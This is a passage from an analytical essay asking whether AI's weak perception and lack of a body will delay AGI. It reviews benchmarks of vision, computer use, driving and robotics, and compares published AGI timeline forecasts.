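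Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging a size or which way someone was facing. Another 41% came from missing something the scene only implied, and 5% from faulty reasoning. Perception errors were the most common even though the team had deliberately excluded questions that tested only sharp eyesight.

Other results support this. More thinking didn't reliably help, and on questions about what had happened before a scene, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 14 points between two of its higher effort settings. But giving the model up to 500 frames of each video instead of 10 raised its score on videos by 17.9 points.

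Tools also helped, but not with every kind of mistake. The researchers ran four models in agent software, which lets a model work in many steps and inspect a picture repeatedly. On a subset of the questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%. Total failures across the four models fell from 944 to 759. Mistakes about depth, where a model took two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space, fell only from 102 to 101.

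Guo and colleagues explain that zooming into a flat image can't restore the depth it has lost. People still answered 94.9% of the physical and spatial questions correctly from the same images, so the images must contain enough information about depth for someone who knows how to read it. People may have learned to read it by walking around and reaching for things, which would support the view that perception needs action.

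On questions about what someone in the scene could reach, GPT-6 Astra got 22% at its highest setting and Claude Opus 5.5 got 59%. Such groups of questions are small, so the exact figures don't mean much. But neither model has a body, and one did far better than the other, so it's too early to conclude that a model can't learn to answer these questions without a body.

### Documents, charts and sound

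For anyone who defines AGI as a remote worker, documents matter more than parked cars, and models look stronger on them. Kimi K3 scores 91.1% on OmniDocBench, which tests how well a model converts document pages into text, according to Hugging Face. Models do worse on specialised charts. *Chartography*, a test from Surge AI, which sells training data, uses graphics such as survival curves from medical trials and candlestick charts of share prices. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score about 71% on it, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.3%. An analyst who misread charts that often would probably lose the job, but without scores from human professionals on the same charts, it is hard to say how far behind the models are.

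Hearing looks closer to solved than sight, at least for speech. GPT-5 got full marks for transcription in 2025. It lost points on questions such as whether "tref" rhymes with "gref" or which of two notes is higher, but these skills matter more for teaching singing than for most desk work. Khoja and Hiscott think the large AI companies have given sound a low priority. They point out that Sesame AI, a small start-up, had better voice models than any of them. Sesame's lead is better evidence about speaking than about hearing, but they also say models have historically learned audio more easily than vision.

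### Which kind of "lacking perception" is left?

Frontier models can take in images and sounds, so the premise that AI lacks senses is false in its simplest form. They still have no sense of touch, taste or smell, which none of these tests cover.

The second sense, that a model learned most of what it knows from text, still fits fairly well, though developers publish too little about their training data for anyone to be sure. Models from 2025 solved matrix puzzles better from a description than from the image, and models from 2026 still misjudge sizes and depth in photographs while excelling at mathematics and code. We would expect this pattern from systems that learned mainly from text. The difference is one of degree, however, and models using tools have already closed most of the gap on BabyVision.

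The premise is most accurate in the third sense, that a system has never acted on the physical world. Models can operate computers, and choosing where to zoom is a small step toward looking around, but a chatbot has never handled a physical object. Robots and driverless cars do act in the world, so the premise is true in this sense only of the general-purpose models that most AGI forecasts are about. This matters for AGI only if general intelligence requires physical action. If it requires only sight and hearing, these tests support, at most, the claim that current AI perceives worse than people do, especially when judging depth, size and what is about to happen.

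## How fast are perception and physical skill improving?

Models' errors in judging depth and size will delay AGI only if they persist for a long time. The argument for a late AGI therefore depends on perception improving more slowly than the other abilities that general intelligence requires.

### Progress measured in minutes

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, and it usually finishes much sooner than the expert.

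METR's regular tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they reveal little about perception. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* looked for the same trend in other areas. It used published scores from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and estimates of how long people need for the tasks.

The method assumes that a model's odds of success fall by the same factor every time a task gets twice as long. The natural logarithm of the odds is β × log₂(h/t), where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which it has an even chance of success), and β sets how steeply the odds fall. Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both h and β. For those, METR set β to 0.6, roughly the average β on its own tasks, so the odds fall by a factor of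 about 1.8 each time task length doubles.

Suppose an invented benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 2, 8 and 32 minutes.

| Model's horizon | Success on 2-minute tasks | On 8-minute tasks | On 32-minute tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 77% | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 16 minutes | 86% | 65% | 35% | 62% |

METR calculated the horizon that would produce each published score. On this benchmark, a model that improves from 50% to 62% has doubled its horizon. METR also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests and, on some benchmarks, lengthened the human times to account for people who failed.

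| Area | Horizon of the best models, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR found no area where progress was clearly slower than exponential. It left out tests that ask questions about videos, because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

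The result for computer use shows that an ability can be far behind and still improve quickly. Suppose two abilities both double their horizons every four months, and one horizon is 64 times shorter than the other. The weaker ability is six doublings, or two years, behind, and it will stay two years behind as long as both keep doubling at that rate. METR's estimate of the lag in computer use was also about two years.

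METR calls the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy. Its estimate for visual computer use is among the least reliable, because it rests on a single benchmark, for which METR had only an overall score. Benchmark tasks take little effort to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on them, so real work is probably harder. Researchers may also tend to write benchmarks for skills that models are about to acquire. Since hardly any of the areas had short time horizons, METR couldn't tell whether lagging abilities tend to catch up or stall.

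### Did computer use catch up?

The benchmark, OSWorld, is a set of 361 tasks on a computer running Linux, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The model receives an instruction and has to carry it out in ordinary programs. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had planned the right steps.

Poor vision or aim can't be the whole explanation for this lag. METR found a similar lag on WebArena, a test of using websites in which models can read the structure and text of the page directly, so they don't need to find buttons in a picture.

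In May 2025, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) put the best OSWorld score at about 42%, compared with about 73% for people, who took a median of 112 seconds a task. Ho expected models to pass 85% by the end of the year. In July, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a repaired version of the benchmark, so older scores aren't strictly comparable with newer ones. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results. The table below gives the best scores over time for single models that work through the screen alone.

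| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Ho's forecast came true about seven months late. At the end of 2025, the best result of any kind was 72.6%, from a system that combined two models and made ten attempts at each task. Another composite system was the first to pass 85%, scoring 90.2% in July 2026.

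METR's method can roughly convert these scores into time horizons. If every task took the median time, corrected for human failures, 43.9% would correspond to a horizon of about two minutes and 86% to about 21 minutes. That is almost three and a half doublings in a year, about as fast as for software tasks. METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's tasks, so the 21-minute figure is much less reliable than the two-minute one.

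*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests models on 108 longer jobs, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one of them, the model has to file an expense claim by following a guide in a PDF, finding the right amounts among receipts and bank records, noticing an email that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency before submitting. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only 20.6% of these jobs, although it had scored 83.5% on the repaired OSWorld.

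The score fell mostly because the jobs in the new benchmark are longer. The same rough calculation gives Opus 4.8 a horizon of about 17 minutes on the old benchmark and about 20 on the new one, though with such crude estimates the close agreement may be partly luck. The real figure may well be lower, since two slightly weaker models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed only 20% to 24% of even the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes.

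Software horizons had grown a great deal in the meantime. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Sixteen hours is 48 times the 20-minute horizon for computer use, a ratio within the range METR had found a year earlier. Computer use therefore seems to have kept pace with software without catching up. Its horizon was still shorter than the one hour that the best models had reached on software by early 2025.

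Scores on the new benchmark have also risen quickly. The best score, which includes partial credit for finished steps, went from 54.8% in June to 77.9% in September, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Yutori sells a competing model, and its leaderboard doesn't give the share of jobs that each model finished completely.

### What holds computer use back now

The reasons models fail have changed more than the size of the gap has. XLANG Lab found that models on the longer jobs rarely had trouble with basic screen control. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and fixing them.

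Forty-five of the 108 jobs need visual or spatial precision, such as rebuilding a part in design software. GPT-5.5 averaged 51.2% partial credit on these and 49.5% on the whole benchmark, so they weren't especially hard for it. Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat worse on the visual jobs (43.9%) than on the whole benchmark (49%). Visual weakness still lowers scores, but problems with memory and checking lower them more.

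The comparison only partly tests vision, because models can often work without using it. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. This is a sensible way to work, but it means that improvement at computer work can come partly from needing vision less often.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored models on more than 2,800 intermediate steps to see where they went wrong, and still lists mistaken clicks among the important kinds of failure. The best models, such as Claude Opus 5, scored about 76%. A later benchmark, OS-Omni, covers Windows, Macs, phones and the web as well as Linux. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that models remained well behind people in November 2026, particularly on long tasks.

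Within about two years, models using computer screens went from failing because they missed the button to failing because they lost track of a two-hour job. If AGI means an AI that can do a remote worker's job, this counts against the premise that perception will come slowly.

### Cars

Self-driving gives the premise more support. METR took its data from a website that collects reports on how far Tesla's system drives before the driver takes over. It converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

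If takeovers happen at random, k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance is one half when t equals k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers therefore has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

METR found that this horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with a little over one year for an ability that doubles every four months.

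Driving is the only area in the comparison that requires a machine to perceive the physical world and act on it at once, and it improved the slowest. However, the figure covers only Tesla. METR thinks that Waymo, whose driverless taxis Brooks counts as only a partial success, is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to calculate its rate. Tesla drivers may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work. And a car has to predict what other drivers will do as well as see them, so perception can't account for all of the slow rate.

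### How robots learn to move

Robots' physical skill is harder to measure. Robocurve, a start-up that builds tests for robots, says on its Y Combinator page that the field of robot evaluation "barely exists", and that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on real machines.

Many robots now use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" directly into movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model that has learned from pictures and text on the internet, so it can already recognise a plate. People then operate a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. The model trains on these recordings by predicting the operator's next movements from the images and the instruction, much as an LLM predicts the next token.

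The first stage helps with objects the robot has never handled. *Robot foundation models* describes Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) as the first system to adapt a vision-language model directly to robot control. RT-2 succeeded with unfamiliar objects 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the previous approach. It had learned something useful about those objects from pictures and text on the internet, which suggests that such data is less detached from the physical world than the strongest versions of the argument claim.

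Later systems have moved beyond laboratories. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In May 2026, Alibaba reported a success rate of 76.9% for its Qwen-VLA on a real two-armed robot in conditions unlike those it had trained on. It also reported 97.9% for the same model on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. The gap suggests that simulated results can overstate real-world performance, though the tasks also differed. Topic Queue's newsletter *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T* cites a recent position paper that raises a related doubt, that VLA models may be getting better at matching words to objects without getting much better at physics.

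Robot developers disagree about where more training data should come from. According to Epoch AI, 1X starts from models that generate video, Skild AI uses huge numbers of simulations with robots of many shapes, and Generalist AI collects recordings of real robots at work. All three expect broad training to work better than training a robot from scratch for each task, as it did for language about a decade ago. Epoch AI sees early signs that they are right. The strongest is that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a broadly trained model.

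Progress in chatbots may not speed up robotics much. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes the two fields as only weakly connected, because robotics laboratories mostly scale up their own models with their own data. The language components they borrow are small. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3. A small model can already identify a mug, and a larger one doesn't necessarily help the robot plan its grasp. If this is right, fast progress on text and screen tasks is poor evidence that robots' manual skills will improve as quickly.

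### V-JEPA 2 and learning from video

LeCun's preferred design offers another way to get physical knowledge without years of remotely controlling robots. V-JEPA 2, which his team at Meta released in June 2025, trains in two stages, and only the second involves a robot.

In the first stage, the system trains on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into vectors. A second network, the predictor, predicts the vectors the encoder would produce for the hidden parts. Because it doesn't have to fill in the missing pixels, it can ignore detail that is impossible to predict.

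In this design, if the encoder gave every clip the same vector, the predictor would always be right and neither network would learn anything. The training prevents this by taking the correct answers from a separate copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

In the second stage, the developers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. This predictor also receives the robot's movements, so it learns how each one changes the scene. A user then gives the robot a picture of the result they want. The system simulates many short sequences of movements, picks the one whose predicted vectors are closest to those of the picture, makes the first movement and then plans again.

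Meta tested the model on robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arms picked up and moved unfamiliar objects with success rates of 65% to 80%. That is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, and suggests that watching video can replace much of the physical practice a robot would otherwise need. But moving a cup across a table is simple, and giving the robot a picture of the goal removes much of the difficulty of a household chore.

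V-JEPA 2 also doesn't settle LeCun's dispute with developers of generative models. Some robot developers now use the video generators he considers a dead end, because a network that can produce convincing footage of a hand grasping a jar must have learned something about grasping. Both approaches learn about the physical world from existing video. If either scales well, the supply of robot recordings will matter less than it seems to now. LeCun's company AMI builds on V-JEPA's ideas, but the best-known evidence for them is still Meta's work on V-JEPA 2.

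### A chatbot with wheels

Researchers have also connected general-purpose models directly to robots. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had GPT-5.1 control a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. After each picture, the model commanded the robot to drive forward for some number of seconds, reverse, or turn by some number of degrees. It then received a new picture, along with all the earlier ones and its own notes.

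The robot had to find a toy penguin and touch it, and it succeeded in four of five trials. In the fifth it got stuck against a table leg, which it couldn't feel because it had no touch sensor. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it succeeded in two of five trials. In one it found the penguin but failed to topple it, and in the other two it never found the penguin.

In one run, the robot drove so far forward that the penguin went out of view. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin must be to the left and turned that way. In another run, the robot hit the penguin, backed up to see whether it had fallen, saw that it hadn't, and rammed it again. GPT-5.1 also made mistakes that a toddler might not. It drove toward the penguin in a slow spiral instead of turning to face it first, and once it lost the penguin and went after a different one across the room.

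Spinelli and Martins see signs of a world model in a system that never had a body. Ten trials with one model and no comparison system can't establish that, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training data to rule out robot footage or simulations. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a model trained on text and pictures can do nothing in a physical room.

But steering is easier than controlling joints. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several models at different levels of control in *Claude plays robotics*. On simulated kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, models that directed the arm's movements themselves succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. They did far better when they supervised a VLA model that handled the movements, though usually slightly worse than the VLA model alone. None could get a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

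Speed is a large part of the problem with legged robots. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time balance needs about 83 commands a second, while current models produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They paused the simulation between commands so that the delay wouldn't decide the results. The models improved from one generation to the next. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 on a combined measure of most of the tests, and Mythos Preview, released about a year later, scored 0.389.

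Two other results suggest that sight is also part of the difficulty. Models that write programs to control a robot do worse when given raw camera images and better when a separate model describes the scene in words, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the best human team had a year earlier with help from an older Claude model. The dog still failed to fetch the ball, according to Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026).

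The newest test shows both how fast these skills are improving and where they are still weak. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid while a separate program kept it upright. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports the scores, which include credit for unfinished tasks.

| Model available by early September | Score | Successor in November | Score |
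|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |

Gains of 25 and 28 points in under three months are very fast progress, though two pairs of models on a new benchmark can't establish a trend. GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models could walk through a warehouse without moving the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms, without using the fingers.

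Some of the slowness comes from the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong reports that Robocurve had one of OpenAI's Astra models use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With better control software and no change to the model, successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Such improvements can come quickly, although four minutes is still very slow for this task.

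### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Brooks argued that robot companies are collecting the wrong data. Most of them film people doing chores or record remote-controlled robots, and hope that enough footage will produce dexterity, as enough text produced fluency in language models. But human dexterity depends heavily on touch. He cited an experiment in which a woman lights a match easily, but fumbles and takes several times as long once her fingertips are numbed, even though she can still see the match and move her fingers.

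A video of the first attempt shows where her fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or how she felt the match begin to slip. Brooks argued that deep learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and store each in a form suited to human senses. Nobody has done this for touch. There is no equivalent of the internet to collect touch data from, and no agreement on what to record.

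Some companies accept part of this. RLWRLD, which makes a model for robot hands, says the best VLA models repeatedly failed at pouring, turning objects in the hand and correcting a slipping grip because they had never received information about contact forces. In the Robots and Startups article *RLDX-1 beats Pi 0.5 and Groot 1.6 on SOTA dexterity benchmarks*, the company concludes that "scale cannot recover a modality the model was never given". RLWRLD sells a model that takes in touch, so it has an interest in this being true. It is also more hopeful than Brooks, since its solution is to add the sensors and carry on.

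People who collect robot data at scale think robots lack intelligence more than hardware. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence said in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that hardware has not been holding robots back. They want to put robots to work early and have them improve by trial and error, which would make every working robot a source of more data. Remote operation gives their view some support. A person operating a robot remotely often can't feel what it touches but still gets a good deal done, so sight must supply part of what is needed. A camera near the gripper can show a sponge flattening or a cup starting to tilt.

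The most striking result on this side comes from Nvidia's ENPIRE system, in which coding models run the whole training process on real robots. They reset the scene, watch the attempts, rewrite the training program and try again without human help. Nvidia reported success rates of about 99% on four tasks that involve a lot of contact. Eight robots that shared their work cut the training time for one task from five hours to two. Topic Queue's *Tencent and Qwen Trained Robot Policies Without Teleoperation* treats this as "a provocation rather than a result", because Nvidia tested a single set-up and released no code.

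Scoring 99 per cent on four practised tasks doesn't refute Brooks, whose claim is about hands that can handle whatever is in a drawer. His claim that touch data is scarce now seems better supported than his view of how long the shortage will last. Nobody recorded much touch data before 2025 because hardly anyone had a use for it, and now well-funded companies do. But they can't copy it from the internet as the makers of language models copied text. Someone has to build a hand with sensors that survive daily use, and a robot or person has to handle objects for an hour to produce each hour of data.

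## Do AI forecasts already count perception?

If an hour of touch data takes someone an hour to produce, robots' hands may well improve slowly. Whether that should change anyone's forecast depends on the fourth premise, that common forecasts leave perception out. The obvious way to check this premise is to read the question each forecaster answered.

That check is limited because the wording of a question shows only what an answer ought to cover, and people can still answer a slightly different question.

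### A forecast that began with the eye

One of the first serious attempts to predict when AI would reach human level started from perception. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) set out to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match a person. Nobody could measure the brain's computing power directly, so he began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because researchers understood it unusually well and robot vision programs already did a similar job.

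About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. In Moravec's account, each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work therefore comes to:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

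This is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina and scaled the figure up to 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

Multiplying by 100,000 is the weak step. It scales by volume, but Moravec also says the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, a hundred times less. He thought computers were doubling in speed every year, so scaling by volume made his forecast between six and seven years later.

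He checked the result against chess. He estimated that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because he had no separate way to find out what fraction Kasparov used.

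Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, before 2030. This has held up rather well. A high-end gaming graphics card now does roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although an operation and an instruction aren't quite the same thing.

The skills have not all followed, and he didn't expect them to arrive at the same time. He compared human abilities to a landscape slowly flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He thought the water would cover those peaks within another half century, by about 2048. In a reply to commentators, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he added that early AI researchers had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to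 reach full intelligence by copying only conscious thought.

Moravec counted perception in his forecast and put it close to last, so not all forecasters have overlooked the senses.

### A lifetime of learning

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that shaped much of the later debate about timelines. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, and then when somebody could afford it. Since nobody knew how much computation was needed, she used several reference points from biology, which she called anchors. They ranged from the computation a brain does in one lifetime to all the computation nervous systems have done during evolution.

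The lifetime anchor is the closest to LeCun's comparison with a child. Suppose a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so everything that person has learned would have taken about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra allowed for machines needing more than this, and gave the anchor only about 5% of the weight in her forecast. Her median for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

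The total includes perception, because a growing brain uses much of its computation for seeing, hearing and moving. Perception hardly affects the date, though. If those activities took up half of the brain's computation and an AI could do without them, the requirement would fall by half. Given how fast affordable computing has grown, that would bring the date forward by a year or two.

The lifetime anchor assumes that developers will have suitable data and a method that learns from it about as well as a child does. LeCun thinks that method is missing. Developers passed 10²⁴ training operations in 2022, and the resulting models could write essays but couldn't clear a table. The fourth premise gets some support here, because estimates of this kind include the computation needed to run a brain that perceives but are little help in judging how hard it is to find out how such a brain learns.

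### The video game and the model car

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has two long-running questions about AGI. Both spell out what a system must do.

The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system has to pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, in which judges talk to it and try to tell it from a person. It also has to work out what the pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, and do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the exam pages. The same system must learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

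Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher standard. According to the copy of the rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to expose it and can send it images and audio as well as text. It must also average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, take a programming test, and assemble a model car (a one-eighth-scale Ferrari or equivalent) from instructions written for people.

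So both questions include perception. Even the "weak" system has to read a page from a picture and play a game by sight, and the stronger one also needs hearing and some manual skill.

The model car makes it tempting to treat the gap between the two medians as the time that forecasters allow for physical skill.

| When Metaculus showed the medians | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
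|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 2 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

In the June list from Metaculus, both dates were later than, or nearly as late as, they had been a year before. Between July and 26 October, the median for the weak system moved almost a year earlier, and the median for the stronger one moved almost two years earlier.

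The gap is only a rough guide to what forecasters allow for robotics, partly because the two questions use very different Turing tests. Metaculus has a separate question about the harder kind, without a robot, called *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In August 2025 its median was March 2029, 22 months after the median for weakly general AI at about the same time and 40 months before the one for the stronger system. On those figures, about a third of the five-year gap had to do with conversation. The comparison is loose, because only 174 people had answered the Turing-test question and about ten times as many had answered the other.

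A longer list of requirements also makes the forecast date later, even if the added requirements are no harder than the rest. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI will pass some test between 2027 and 2037, with every date equally likely, so her median is 2032. Suppose she then adds a second, independent test that is equally hard. The chance that AI has passed both by year t is ((t − 2027)/10)², which doesn't reach 50% until early 2034, two years after her original median. In reality, progress on one test usually means progress on the other, so the effect would be smaller, but it must account for some of the 40 months.

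Assembling the model car is also an easier test than it may sound, because one demonstration is enough and the rules allow people to equip the system with suitable robot hardware. Brooks doesn't expect robots in real use to have dexterity comparable to human hands until after 2036. Even if he's right, a laboratory robot could still assemble one model Ferrari in 2030.

On the October list, the middle half of the forecasts for the weak question ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029, so about a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Either some forecasters hadn't updated their answers recently, or they thought an existing system could meet the conditions but nobody had shown it yet. The second explanation is plausible because the conditions include playing a forty-year-old video game, and people may not have tested the leading models on it.

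Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and many follow AI closely, so their dates may be earlier than those of AI experts in general. This matters less for the gap than for the dates.

### Desk work by 2050

A forecast that leaves robots out is a better test of whether long timelines depend on robots. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

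Its definition of AGI covers mainly non-physical occupations, so it doesn't require a robotic hand. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises it as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

The panel's dates are still late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median forecast gave an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%. Without the assumption, AGI would become more likely than not some time after 2050.

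These experts do think AI is important. Among those who answered both the first and eighth rounds of the survey, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

So a person can expect AGI around the middle of the century without considering robots at all. If missing perception were the main reason for long timelines, and perception meant touch and movement, then excluding manual work should have made the dates much earlier than mid-century. We can't say how much earlier the exclusion made them, because the institute didn't ask the same people about physical work.

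We can learn less from the result about sight and hearing. Architects read plans, radiologists look at scans and managers sit through video calls, so an AI that beats the best people in those jobs has to see and hear well. Some of the panel may have chosen a late date for that reason, but they may also have been thinking of the high standard or the need for AI to be affordable. The institute also counts AGI as arriving when more than half of the panel would agree that it exists, which could be some time after somebody builds it.

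### Folding laundry and wiring houses

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked AI researchers similar questions several times since 2016. The questions cover all work, including physical work. For the round reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals.

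Some forecasters estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions cover the work of plumbers, surgeons and cooks, so both require touch and movement as well as sight.

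AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives a median date of 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2110 for every occupation. These dates ought to be similar, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The curve fitted to the answers about occupations doesn't reach an 80% chance until 2843. The same analysis combines both sets of answers, with some changes of method, and gets 2073. It also finds that other writers have quoted the earlier, task-based date much more often.

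A change of wording that should have made no difference moved the median by 63 years. Any allowance for perception in these answers would almost certainly be smaller than that, so it would be hard to find. The shift also suggests that many respondents don't work through what a definition includes. Someone who pictures a chatbot when she reads "every task" and a plumber when she reads "every occupation" would give very different dates. If that is what happened, the fourth premise could be true of the respondents even though it is false of the question.

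The survey's more specific questions are harder to misread. One asks when AI will be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee. In the 2024 report, the median answer was within ten years, long before the date given for AI being able to do every task. The median was 17 years for installing the electrical wiring in a new house and 22 years for proving a theorem good enough for a top mathematics journal.

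Researchers therefore expected a machine to wire a house before it could do publishable mathematics. This is the reverse of the order in Moravec's landscape, which has matched events better so far. Models now excel at mathematics, but none of the nine that Artificial Analysis tested in November 2026 could get laundry into a simulated washing machine. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for a robot folding laundry as well as a shop employee was under six years, but no robot could do so by 2022.

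These are only a few tasks, but they suggest a more defensible version of the fourth premise, which is that AI researchers did consider physical skill but seem to have been too optimistic about it. The disagreement is then about how fast robots will improve, and one side could turn out to be wrong. A reader can't settle it by adding some years for perception, as if the forecasts had left it out.

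Laundry can also mislead in the other direction, by making physical work look too easy. In IEEE Spectrum, a roboticist explains that basic folding is in "a sweet spot" for current techniques. He argues that a robot that can fold a shirt looks as if it could do anything, but that general-purpose manual work will need new inventions. Some of the hardest physical problems, as well as mental ones, may therefore remain after robots can fold laundry. This means the years between folding laundry and doing every task can't measure how much longer AI will take to master thinking than handling objects.

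### Engineering or a breakthrough?

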